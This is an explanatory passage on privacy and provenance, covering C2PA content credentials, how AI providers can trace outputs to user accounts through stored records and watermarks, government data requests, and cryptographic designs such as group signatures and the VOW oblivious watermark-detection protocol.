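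The software in this story produced a cryptographically valid record. The harm came from a default setting and a screen that didn't explain it. A preview of the information before the software signs the file, which C2PA's guidance already recommends, might have protected her. But the coalition can't force companies to follow its guidance, and certification seems unlikely to catch every such default. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine how the products work.

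A core credential without the identity assertion would have served her better. The recipients could still have confirmed that a recognised program had signed the clip and that nobody had altered it since.

### How much evidence there is

The filmmaker is fictional and comes from one of the seven adversarial scenarios around which WITNESS built its report. The report has an accompanying research paper and draws on the views of journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. Other scenarios include a reporter whom a government finds through an "anti-disinformation" law and a local newsroom whose part in a foreign outlet's investigation becomes known. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* mentions another, in which somebody loses a role checking content because a government dislikes their politics. WITNESS is itself a member of C2PA, and *Trustworthy by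 Design*, its account of the launch, calls for safeguards while the technology is still taking shape. Scenarios are useful for finding weak points in a system, but they don't measure how often people get hurt.

Between October 2023 and mid-2025, the World Privacy Forum read the specifications and developers' public discussions, and interviewed people who had built or tested C2PA products. It concluded that the standard has implications for privacy and identity, that redaction has limits, and that a missing credential can count against a file. One specialist who had tested C2PA for an election observation mission warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata" that identifies a phone and its owner. The review establishes what the standard permits and what some practitioners fear, but the Forum didn't sample published files to find out how many contain a name or a location.

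In the conference talk *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, Taddist (2025) examined news publishers' workflows and reported that poor implementation can disclose a journalist's identity, location or equipment.

A C2PA task force adapted a harms framework from Microsoft and a human rights framework from the consultancy BSR, consulted outside groups, and rated dozens of potential harms. C2PA (2024) rated the loss of options for anonymity and pseudonymity as high in both severity and likelihood, five months after the coalition removed identity from the core standard. It rated laws that force journalists to identify themselves as high in severity and moderate in likelihood.

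These ratings are fairly rough judgements. The danger that people will have to use credentials to take part in creative markets or rank well on social media appears twice in the table, in almost identical words, with a moderate likelihood under "forced association" and a high one under "amplification of power inequality". But the coalition has every reason to present its standard favourably, so its high rating for lost anonymity deserves some weight.

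### Can people leave their details out?

Supporters of C2PA can point to three privacy protections, each of which helps some people more than others: identity is optional, creators can redact sensitive fields, and anyone can remove the metadata altogether. These claims are all at least partly true.

The option to leave out identity helps only people who know it exists, and the filmmaker didn't. In organisations, someone else may make the decision. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* warns that once a company builds identity assertions into its publishing pipeline, every file that passes through exports its creator's identity. This source is a software company's blog post rather than a test of products, but the mechanism is plausible. The standard's language on choice has also weakened. An earlier specification described creators and publishers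 as "always" in control, whereas a later version, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, only "strongly" encourages companies to provide that control.

Redaction deletes certain assertions while keeping the rest of the signed history. To remove a location, for example, the software writes a new manifest that keeps the camera details, leaves out the coordinates, and records that a redaction took place. A reader may still see what type of information is missing. Redaction can't remove the list of actions, such as crops and colour changes, because the standard treats these as essential to the file's history.

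Redacting one copy of a picture does not change the others. If the photographer has already sent the original to an agency, the agency still has the coordinates. If she has stored the original manifest in an online repository, somebody could also use the redacted picture to find that manifest and recover the location. The picture may contain a watermark that leads to the repository, or the repository may match the picture by its fingerprint. C2PA acknowledges this in its harms model and recommends that creators choose whether to use repositories and be able to delete manifests from them. Deletion works if the repository cooperates and nobody has already copied the manifest.

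Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's GPS coordinates in an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash skips, so the owner can delete them without breaking the signature. However, anyone else can also change them without breaking it. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into a Pixel photograph, and a certified validator displayed it without detecting the change. An editor therefore can't rely on those coordinates to establish where a picture was taken. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using additional signatures instead, which should allow deletion without permitting undetected changes.

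Removing the metadata is the simplest protection, and it often happens by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most upload paths strip credentials, as screenshots do. The filmmaker could have protected herself by re-encoding her clip if she had known it contained metadata. But a platform that strips a file on upload has already received the metadata, and deleting it from one copy doesn't delete it from other people's copies. Removal also destroys the evidence that the clip is unaltered, which a newsroom may need before it can use footage from a stranger.

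Accidental stripping of metadata may also become less dependable as a privacy protection. Quinn (2025), in slides for the news industry, calls this stripping an obvious shortcoming and describes work on watermarks to overcome it. A watermark that survives a screenshot can reconnect the picture to its full record online. This helps a photographer who wants credit, but it removes the protection for one who took the screenshot to remove her name. A design that reconnects files should therefore let creators decide which records a stranger can retrieve, and should keep names out of those records unless the creator asks for them.

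### From optional to compulsory

The filmmaker used C2PA because her distributors required it. Other creators may face milder pressure to use it. Lynch and Hanna, two Google employees writing about the company's phones, describe a plan to sort media by whether it carries verifiable proof of how it was made. Paquin expects platforms to flag or prioritise files with a verified origin. C2PA says that a missing credential doesn't make content untrustworthy, but in its own harms table it rates the likelihood that audiences will discredit media without one as high. If unsigned footage gets less attention, a witness who stays out of the system is at a disadvantage.

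These pressures apply to credentials in general, which don't have to contain a name. A distributor could require a core C2PA record and let the filmmaker decide whether to add an identity assertion. But once credentials are mandatory, requiring a name in them takes only a small change. WITNESS points out that a government could, without any change to the specification, make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. C2PA's harms model includes a similar case, in which a state issues digital certificates to its citizens and laws then require people to sign what they post. It also lists AI tools that make users sign in with personal details and put those details in the credentials, whether or not anyone requires it.

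Techdirt considers it "close to inevitable" that identity rules will be added to a marking mandate. It gives no example of a law that has done this, so that seems too strong. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term risk is a well-meaning regulator who makes C2PA credentials compulsory without realising what some products attach to them. That seems right to me, given how defaults work. A mandate could avoid this by specifying the fields it requires and barring companies from making names a condition of compliance.

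### One certificate per photograph

Google's Pixel 10 phones use each key and certificate to sign only one image, which prevents anyone from linking images through a shared certificate (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Someone who compares an anonymous photograph with one posted under a real name finds two unrelated keys, even if the same phone took both photographs.

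The phone still has to get all those certificates from Google, which runs the certificate authority. Google has the phone's security hardware prove that the request comes from a genuine app on a genuine device, without identifying the user. A conventional system would ask the user to log in, which would give the authority a list of who received which certificate. Lynch and Hanna add that Google's authority doesn't log information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to somebody. They conclude that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to link a user's images.

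Paquin is more cautious, and classes one-use certificates as hidden from verifiers but not from the issuer, because an authority can recognise a certificate that it issued. The two accounts are compatible, since recognising a certificate doesn't reveal who requested it unless the authority kept a record of the request. But if a phone fetched 30 certificates in one session and the server logged the session, the log would link 30 photographs, and an IP address in it might lead to their owner. The keys protect the owner from other people, but protection from Google depends partly on its logging policy, which Google could change and outsiders can't check from a photograph.

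One-use certificates also don't change the other metadata fields. Two pictures with the same coordinates and nearly the same time probably came from the same person, even if they were signed with different keys. The credential also still identifies the camera app. This matters little for a phone with many owners, but a specialist app with 40 users would expose them to the same search as the war crimes group.

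The privacy that one-use certificates provide can make fakes harder to trace. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but one validator still accepted the signature months later. C2PA makes revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. When a camera reuses its certificate, a working revocation system can cast doubt on every picture the camera signed, whereas revoking a one-use certificate affects only one picture. If the certificate authority has kept no record of which certificates went to the same phone, neither it nor the fact-checker who exposed one fake can find the others from that phone.

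Paquin has built prototypes of two methods that hide the signer from the issuer as well. With BBS signatures, a news agency gives a photographer a credential, from which the photographer derives a new proof for each picture. The proof reveals only that the signer belongs to the agency. The other method replaces an ordinary certificate with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a trusted authority issued a valid certificate without revealing which certificate it was. C2PA doesn't yet support BBS signatures, and existing validators can't read the zero-knowledge version without modification.

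An agency might welcome being unable to tell which of its photographers signed a photo, because no government could then force it to name them. But it also could not find out who had signed a fake. And if the agency has only one photographer in the city where the photo was taken, proof that the signer belongs to the agency is enough to identify them.

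## How provider records lead from content to a person

Because people use AI systems through accounts, providers can usually name the person who generated a piece of content if a government asks, unlike a news agency that can't tell which of its photographers signed a picture. If a provider has kept copies of its outputs, it can search them for a text or picture found online and see which account received it. This works even if the content carries an anonymous watermark or no mark at all.

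Suppose a nurse has a chatbot write a 600-word complaint about unsafe staffing at her hospital and posts it under a false name. The hospital gets a court order. The provider searches its stored outputs, finds the conversation and looks up the account. If she pays for the service, the account probably includes her name and card details. If she uses a free account with a throwaway email address, the provider may still have the network address she connected from, which her internet company can match to a household.

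### Searching stored outputs

An exact search is easy but misses a text that somebody has reworded. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, designed a search that tolerates rewording. The provider stores everything its model writes. It compares a suspect text with every stored one, takes the highest similarity score, and reports a match if that score passes a threshold. One way to score similarity is to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate

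score = the largest value, over all stored texts i, of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

where y′ is the vector for the suspect text and yᵢ is the vector for stored text i. An identical text scores 1. BM25, an older search-engine formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, worked better in their tests.

Three language models wrote answers of about 300 tokens, which a paraphrasing program then reworded at its strongest setting. With the threshold set so that 1% of human-written texts matched by mistake, the BM25 search still found at least 96% of the reworded answers. A green-list watermark, tested on two of the models, was still detectable in only 51% and 56% of their reworded answers.

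Those searches covered just 3,000 stored texts per model. In a larger test, when the database grew from one million texts to 15 million, the share of paraphrases found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for imitations of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for imitations of Wikipedia articles. Text length mattered more than database size. The search found fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases, and its success levelled off at around 50 tokens. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the search's accuracy by 75%.

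Storage is not much of an obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had two billion visits a month in 2023. At 500 tokens per visit and about five bytes per token, a month of output would take up five terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. ChatGPT is much busier now, but a company that can afford to run the model could cheaply store even a hundred times as much text.

Errors are a more serious problem, because a search good enough for detection may be much too loose for tracing. If a platform ran a million human-written posts through a search with a 1% error rate, it would get about 10,000 false matches, each pointing to a real customer. A provider can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match. A long passage that matches word for word is strong evidence that the text passed through that account.

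A match still isn't proof that the account holder wrote the text. Models sometimes recite famous passages from memory, such as the Gettysburg Address, so anyone who was given the same passage would match. A reader of the nurse's post could also paste it into the same chatbot for a spelling check, which would put a nearly identical text in the reader's account. Timestamps help here, since an output generated after the post appeared can't be its source.

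A searchable archive also creates a risk for people who never publish anything. If outsiders can submit texts for matching, they can test guesses about what is in other people's conversations. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the service to trusted users, returning only a yes or no, and capping the number of queries. The World Privacy Forum (2024) raised the same risk in comments to NIST and asked for more testing of the method.

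### Fingerprints and serial numbers

Pictures take up more room than text, so a provider might keep only fingerprints of them. A billion one-megabyte pictures would fill 1,000 terabytes. A cryptographic hash, the kind in a Content Credential, matches only exact copies. A perceptual fingerprint depends on broad features, such as the pattern of light and dark, so a resized or compressed copy has nearly the same fingerprint as the original.

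This tolerance leads to false matches. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits, and two pictures match if no more than 8 bits differ. If fingerprints were spread evenly, an unrelated picture would match any particular stored one about once in 3.6 billion tries. Against a billion stored pictures, it would have roughly a 24% chance of matching at least one. A 256-bit fingerprint with the same proportional tolerance would make the chance of a false match negligible, and a billion of them would take up only 32 gigabytes. But real fingerprints cluster because many pictures look alike. Two customers who both ask for a cat in a spacesuit, for example, may get similar pictures.

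If a provider deletes the original conversations and pictures and keeps only their fingerprints, someone who steals the database can't read the conversations or see the pictures. But an investigator who has a published picture can still compute its fingerprint and look it up, so deleting the originals doesn't help users stay anonymous when they publish them.

A provider can avoid similarity searches by giving each output a random serial number, placing it in the metadata or a watermark, and recording which account received it. As with encrypted account numbers, only the provider could tell that two pictures came from the same account. The World Privacy Forum warns that when a watermark refers to provenance data kept in separate systems, the data may be copied to several places, each of which creates another opportunity for misuse.

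All these methods work only if someone kept the right record. If the nurse used a writing app built on another company's model, the model's provider might know only that the app sent the request, so the hospital would also have to ask the app's maker.

### What investigators have asked for

In the best-documented case, an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the administrator of several hidden websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The agent obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to disclose information about whoever had entered the prompts, including names, addresses, payment data and other conversations. Brewster (2025) reported on the warrant in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* after a court in Maine unsealed it. The prompts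 apparently had nothing to do with the alleged crimes, as Gizmodo noted, but were useful because they were distinctive.

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI apparently replied with a spreadsheet, the contents of which aren't public. The authorities arrested a suspect, but the published accounts don't establish that OpenAI's data led them to him. The headline of heise online's *Precedent* credits that data with the identification, and *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) says the request helped to solve the case, but Pfefferkorn reports the spreadsheet and the arrest without connecting them. Either way, the warrant shows that investigators can go to a provider with a few passages of unmarked text and ask which user generated them.

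Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow, since it was limited to one account that had received particular long replies, but she worries about broader ones. Police have asked Google for everyone who searched for a given street address, a list that could include an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. They might similarly ask a chatbot company for everyone who requested help with a complaint about the nurse's hospital. That list would include the nurse, along with any patients and journalists who had made similar requests.

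OpenAI's rules seem to exclude such a demand. Its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US authorities to have at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for conversations, and each request must unambiguously identify the account. The company also notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional. But Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that a company able to find one account from its prompts can presumably return a list of accounts too.

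US courts haven't settled how far such searches may go. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they get phone location records from Google, even if the records cover only a short period. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) explain in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the Court didn't decide what would make a search for unknown users reasonable, so lower courts will have to set the limits on AI prompt searches. NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, argues in its publication *Chatrie v. United States* that AI prompts deserve the same protection as search queries.

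Government requests to OpenAI for user data are rising quickly from a low base. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 for the second half of 2025, with data disclosed from at most 392 accounts. The figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page add up to 794 for the first half of 2026. The 309 requests from late 2025 exclude national security demands, which OpenAI reports separately and may publish only as a range, 0 to 249 for that half-year. The counts also don't separate requests that started with a name from those that started with a piece of content, so they don't show how common the Maine method is.

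Providers also report users without waiting for a demand, and a user need not have published anything to be reported. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request, though several reports may concern one person. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that a report may include information about the user and that the clearing house passes reports to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida case in which Anthropic alerted the police to a woman's conversation with Claude. She had allegedly threatened a shooting at a sheriff's office, and deputies went to her home and arrested her.

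Private parties, such as the hospital in the example, can also request records. OpenAI has a separate process for civil subpoenas and notifies the user first where possible (OpenAI, 2026). Civil cases can also affect how long records last. During a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, a court order made OpenAI keep consumer conversations indefinitely. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A court order can therefore override a company's promise to delete chats after a month, although it can't preserve records that the company never created.

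### Printer dots and the Reality Winner case

Printer makers set a precedent for traceable content decades before generative AI. Many colour printers mark every page with yellow dots, invisible to the naked eye, that identify the manufacturer, the machine and the time of printing. Researchers at TU Dresden studied 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and wrote software to decode the dots (*Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). The dots were a measure against counterfeiting, but they also appear on ordinary documents such as school newsletters. The public learned about them only in 2004.

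Like an anonymous serial number in an AI picture, the dots don't identify a person without other records. An investigator has to find out who owned the printer and who was using it at that minute.

People often cite Reality Winner's case as proof that this works. In May 2017 Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news outlet, which published a scan. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2017) showed how to read the dots in the scan, which encoded a serial number and a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May. The Salt Lake Tribune (2017) reported that others got the same result. With that information, the agency could have found the printer and checked who had used it.

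In *Criminal Complaint*, Garrick (2017), the FBI agent who sought Winner's arrest, described a different route to her. The outlet had given the agency a copy of the report while preparing its story. The pages looked creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. An audit found that six people had printed the report, and of their desk computers, only Winner's showed email contact with the outlet. She admitted the leak on 3 June, two days before Graham published his post.

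Garrick's affidavit didn't mention the dots, though he noted that it left out some of what he knew, so the agency may have read them privately. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018), like many accounts, says the dots helped catch her, but the affidavit doesn't support that. The records it describes would have been just as useful if the paper had been unmarked. An employer that logs its staff's use of a company chatbot has similar records, and could use them to investigate a leaked AI-written memo without reading a watermark.

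### The case for tracing accounts

A check that shows only that AI was involved doesn't help some victims. A woman who finds a sexual image of herself online already knows that it is fake. She can ask websites to remove it, but whoever made it can produce another the same evening. If the provider can trace the picture to an account, it can close the account, preserve the evidence, and look for images of other women who don't yet know about them. The AI provider's records may be the only ones that lead to the person who made the picture, since a website's records might lead only to whoever posted it.

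Suppose a father gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice asking for bail money. The police can learn very little from that one recording. If the voice company can match it to an account, it may find a payment card and 300 more recordings with other families' names in them. It could then warn people who haven't paid yet. The company might also learn from the card that it had banned the customer before, and that they had returned under a new email address.

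Account records can also reveal the organisation behind a deception. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). OpenAI concluded from these requests that the effort was large and sustained, which would have been hard to see from individual social media posts.

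Tracing can also protect the innocent. If the police suspect a former husband of making the sexual image, the provider's log might show that someone else's account produced it.

Criminals can avoid being traced through provider records by using open models or stolen accounts, but many aren't that careful. The administrator in the Maine case allegedly ran hidden websites and still discussed his ChatGPT prompts with a stranger. Even if tracing caught only people like him, it would help their victims a lot.

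### Recording everyone to find a few

A provider doesn't know in advance which output will matter, so it has to keep records of everyone's. According to MediaNama's *AI Content Detection Tools Like Watermarking Might Risk Personal Privacy* (2025), the Consumer Unity and Trust Society, a consumer group, argued in a report that tracking everyone risks "treating all users as potential offenders". It gives the examples of a human rights advocate who uses AI to expose government abuses and a domestic violence survivor who needs support without being found.

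ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). Excluding national security cases, OpenAI gave governments data from about one account for every two million of those users in the second half of 2025. Child safety reports are far more common, but even if every report from early 2026 concerned a different person, they would cover only about one user in 6,000.

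If the nurse believes, rightly or wrongly, that the hospital could find her, she may not write the complaint, and the staffing problem may continue. Nobody will record this as a harm of tracing, because no complaint will exist. She could write it without AI, but somebody who needs help with the language may not have that choice.

This objection is stronger against records that a company keeps longer, or makes searchable, only to trace people than against records with other uses. Many users want the provider to save their chats, and the company needs some logs to run the service and stop abuse. A reasonable compromise might be to delete tracing records after a month or two unless somebody complains, and to preserve the relevant ones if they do. This wouldn't hurt a father who reports a scam the next day, but a woman who discovers a picture a year later would lose her best chance of finding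 out who made it.

### Identification only under conditions

Cryptographers have tried to design systems in which authors stay anonymous unless something specific happens. In a group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, any member of a group can sign for the group. A verifier learns that some member signed but can't tell which one, or whether the same member signed two items. An opening authority has a key that reveals the signer.

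In a common version, an issuer gives each new member a secret credential. To sign a picture, the member's software encrypts the member's identity with the opening authority's public key. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity belongs to a member who holds the matching credential, so nobody can sign with meaningless data or another person's identity instead. Anyone can check the proof, but only the opening authority can decrypt the identity.

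This wouldn't protect the nurse from a provider that also logs her requests under her name, because the provider could ignore the signature and read the log. To protect her, the provider would have to accept requests from anonymous members, avoid recording network addresses, and separate payment from use. Group signatures also typically take more than a thousand bits, while Google's partner watermark holds only 136. A picture would therefore have to carry the signature in its metadata, which is fragile, and pasted text couldn't carry one at all.

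A single opening authority could abuse its key or lose it to a thief, so a designer may split the key among several holders. For example, the key can be the height at which a line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, with each holder given a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is consistent with every possible key. Using a curve instead of a line can require more than two holders to combine their points. In practice, holders can use their shares to help decrypt one signature without anyone reassembling the whole key.

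Suppose five bodies hold shares and any three together can identify an author. The holders might be the provider, a court, a data protection authority, a press freedom group and a victims' organisation. The author has to trust that no three of them will collude, and a victim's justified request fails if three refuse it. If all five are in one country, a single law could compel them all.

A government can also widen the conditions for opening signatures after people have published. It might begin with child abuse and fraud and later add defamation. If the holders still have their shares of the key, the new rule applies to every signed picture already in circulation, including those published by people who relied on the old rule. The holders could prevent this by destroying their shares each year and starting again with a new key, but older crimes would then become untraceable too. Publishing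 the number of openings would at least let people notice if it rose from ten a year to ten thousand. Google's experience suggests that it might. Pfefferkorn recounts that after the company began complying with warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received.

Another possible condition, proposed for encrypted messaging, is that a recipient complains. In 2021 Charlotte Peale, Saba Eskandarian and Dan Boneh proposed a way for a messaging platform to find the original author of a reported message without reading other messages. In simplified form, the author's app sends the platform a commitment, which is a value that fixes the message's content without revealing it. The platform returns a tag that ties the commitment to the author's encrypted identity. The tag travels with the message whenever somebody forwards it.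 A recipient who complains gives the platform the message and its tag, and the platform checks that they match and decrypts the author's identity. It doesn't learn who forwarded the message.

Here one hostile recipient can put a writer at risk of being identified. If the nurse's complaint reached a hospital manager, the manager could report it as abuse, and the nurse would depend on the platform to reject the report. Police who seized a recipient's phone could also report it. A platform could wait for several reports before opening a tag, but an organised group could file that many, and a private threat may have only one recipient to report it.

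An AI provider would have to change the scheme because, unlike an encrypted messenger, it sees the content its model produces. It could attach a tag to each output, then delete the output and the record of who received it. A victim who had a copy with the tag intact could still ask the provider to identify the author, but a thief who broke into the provider would find no archive to search. Users would have to trust that the provider had deleted the outputs and records.

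No major generative AI provider has announced that it uses group signatures, split opening keys or complaint tags to trace its outputs. Under OpenAI's published policy, the company itself keeps the records, judges whether each request is valid, and looks up the user.

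## Checking content without showing it to the provider

A provider can search its records for a text only if somebody gives it the text. A verifier may hand it over unintentionally by using the provider's detector.

### What an online detector learns

Suppose the nurse sends her complaint to a journalist instead of posting it. The journalist wonders whether a chatbot invented it, so she uploads it to the provider's online detector. Luan and colleagues point out that Google's SynthID portal works this way. The provider now has the complaint, the journalist's account and the time of the check, and it can keep all three unless the law or its own terms forbid it. It could learn that a reporter is looking into the hospital before the newspaper publishes anything. If it also stores its outputs, it could search them for the complaint and find the nurse's account.

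Courts can order a provider to hand over its log of uploads, and thieves can steal it, even though most providers would have no reason to examine the log themselves.

Other verifiers also have text they want to keep private. A company might want to know how much of its unpublished code came from an AI system. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who wants to check a summary of their medical record. It also argues that if a company is accused in court of generating an offensive text, it makes little sense to ask that same company whether the text carries its watermark. An ordinary detector gives the person asking no way to check its answer.

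Publishing the watermark key would solve both problems but create a worse one. An ordinary green-list watermark uses the same key to add the mark and detect it, so anyone could put the provider's mark on text the provider never produced.

Cryptographers have tried three ways to avoid showing the content to the provider. A public detection key lets the verifier run the whole check themselves, while the provider keeps a separate secret key for marking. In oblivious detection, the service helps compute the result without seeing the content. A zero-knowledge proof lets whoever holds the watermark key prove a claim about a mark without revealing the key. Despite its name, the proof doesn't necessarily keep the content private.

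### How VOW works

VOW, the protocol by Luan and colleagues, is a form of oblivious detection for green-list watermarks. Normally the service rebuilds the green lists and counts the green tokens itself. In VOW, the verifier counts the green tokens, and the service performs only the calculations that need the secret key.

Before marking any outputs, the provider publishes a signed setup record containing a public key that corresponds to its secret watermark key. The record also fixes everything else that could affect a result, such as how to split a text into tokens, what share of tokens is green, how to treat repeats, and which statistical test and threshold to use, so the provider can't change the rules after it learns who is asking. The provider also declares which of its outputs it will mark.

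The journalist's software splits the complaint into tokens and pairs each one with the two tokens before it, because those three together determine the colour. In "the ward had two nurses", one pair joins "ward had" to "two". The software drops any repeated pairs.

**Blinding.** The software hashes each pair to a number and raises that number to a random secret power, called the blind. The real protocol uses powers of up to 77 digits, but small numbers modulo 23 work in the same way. (Modulo 23 means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.) Suppose a pair hashes to 4 and the blind is 3. The software computes

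4³ = 64 ≡ 18 (mod 23)

and sends 18 to the service.

The service can't work out the input from 18. If the pair had hashed to 2 and the blind had been 6, the service would also have received 18, because 2⁶ is 64 too. This small system has ten possible inputs and ten possible blinds, and every input produces 18 with exactly one of the blinds, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the service tell which input was used. The software picks a new blind for every pair, so if the journalist checked the same complaint again, the service would receive unrelated numbers.

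**Keyed evaluation.** The service raises what it receives to the power of its secret key. If the key is 5, it returns

18⁵ ≡ 3 (mod 23).

**Proof.** A dishonest service could use the wrong key to make a marked text look unmarked, so the service must attach a proof that it used the key that matches the setup record. Suppose the record lists the number 2 and its fifth power, which is 9 modulo 23. The proof shows that the same hidden power turns 2 into 9 and 18 into 3, without revealing that the power is 5. Anyone could find the 5 by trial and error here, but that isn't feasible with the much larger numbers used in practice. One 64-byte proof covers every pair in the text. If even one answer is wrong, the proof fails and the software rejects the whole batch.

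**Unblinding.** The software now has to remove its blind of 3. Powers of 4 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 = 12 is one more than 11, so raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3:

3⁴ = 81 ≡ 12 (mod 23).

This is the number the service would have computed from the original input, since 4⁵ = 1,024 ≡ 12. The journalist now has the keyed result for her pair, which the service computed without learning the pair or revealing the key.

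**Local count.** The software hashes the 12 together with the original pair and reads the output as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below one half, the token is green. After doing this for every pair, the software counts the green tokens and applies the test in the setup record. With 200 distinct pairs and a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a text needs at least 131 green tokens to count as marked. The service never sees the count or the answer. It can refuse to take part, but it can't make a wrong answer pass the checks.

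Users can also use the published key to check whether a provider has secretly given each account its own key. A user can test some of their own long outputs against the single key in the setup record. If the test detects the watermark, the provider used the shared key, because text marked with a different key would look unmarked. The test doesn't rule out a second, hidden watermark in the same text.

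### Accuracy and cost

At the setting that gave six false positives in a million texts, VOW detected 99.4% of marked texts with 200 tokens and 93.6% of those with 100. The marked texts were unedited output from a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-3B. As with other watermarks, a negative result means little if somebody has edited the text.

VOW's computation for a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, not counting the time to send data, compared with 118 milliseconds for a standard green-list detector on the same machine. VOW transfers about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains. For the nurse's 600 words, that is roughly 50 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

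The provider has to do more of the extra computation, because its software makes a separate keyed calculation for each word the model considers. When the model wrote one text at a time, the average time per token rose from 25 milliseconds to between 31 and 44, depending on how the model chose its words. With 32 texts at once, generation took 1.8 to 2.7 times as long as without a watermark, whereas one standard green-list method added only 25%. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people would need a good reason to accept that slowdown.

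Anthropic also couldn't add VOW to Claude's existing watermark, which uses SynthID-Text's tournament sampling. VOW needs a green-list watermark that decides each token's colour separately, and Luan and colleagues say that detectors with another structure need different methods. Anthropic would therefore need a new protocol or a new watermark.

### What VOW leaves exposed

The service learns how many evaluations the verifier requested, which is the number of distinct pairs in the text. This number could help a provider that stores its outputs find the one being checked. If it has a million outputs, spread evenly over lengths of up to 2,000 pairs, about 500 would have the same number of pairs as the complaint. If the nurse sent the chatbot's text unedited, hers is one of the 500, and the provider might narrow the list further by looking for outputs about hospitals. The journalist could disguise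 the length by adding dummy pairs, but VOW's record of a check requires an exact match between the pairs and the text, so the record's format would have to allow for them.

VOW also doesn't hide which account made a request or when. If the provider restricts its detector to approved organisations, as Anthropic does, it will know which newspaper is asking.

Besides the yes or no, the verifier learns the colour of every pair and the exact count, which an ordinary detector wouldn't reveal. Open access to a detector can help people weaken or imitate a watermark, and detailed results make this easier. An ordinary service can watch for suspicious patterns in what people submit, but VOW's service can't read the submissions. It could limit queries per account, but verifiers would then need accounts, which a cautious journalist would want to avoid.

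After a check, the journalist can keep a record that lets a court confirm the result without the key or the provider's cooperation. The record contains the blinded numbers, the service's replies and proof, the blinds, the result, and a reference to the setup record. The court's expert also needs the complaint itself. The expert derives the pairs from it, repeats the blinding, checks the proof and counts again. VOW lets the journalist choose who sees the complaint, but she can't prove the result to somebody who hasn't seen it.

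She should guard this record as carefully as the complaint. It includes the blinds, so a thief could undo the blinding and recover the hashed pairs. Because the hash function is public and the pairs overlap, a thief who has guessed three consecutive tokens can find the next in at most about 152,000 tries, one for each token in the vocabulary that Luan and colleagues used. A computer could probably rebuild the whole text. A verifier who doesn't expect a dispute would do better to delete the blinds.

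Even a valid record can mislead a court. A verifier who wants a negative result can submit a short excerpt, in which the mark is harder to detect, and a verifier who wants a positive result can try several setup records and show only the one that passed. Luan and colleagues recommend choosing the text and setup record before the check.

### Detection keys that anyone can use

With a publicly detectable watermark, the journalist doesn't need to contact the provider. In the design by Fairoze and colleagues, the provider keeps the signing key secret, even from verifiers, but anyone can have the matching public key.

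The model first writes an opening block of text as usual. The provider's software hashes this block and signs the hash, which produces a string of bits that only the provider could have made. The software then hides these bits in the text that follows. For each bit, the model writes a short run of tokens, and the software hashes the run to a single 0 or 1. If the result doesn't match the bit, the software discards the run and the model tries again. To check a text, the verifier's software hashes the opening block, reads the bits from the later runs and tests the signature with the public key. An error-correcting code makes up for passages so predictable that the model has no alternative wording.

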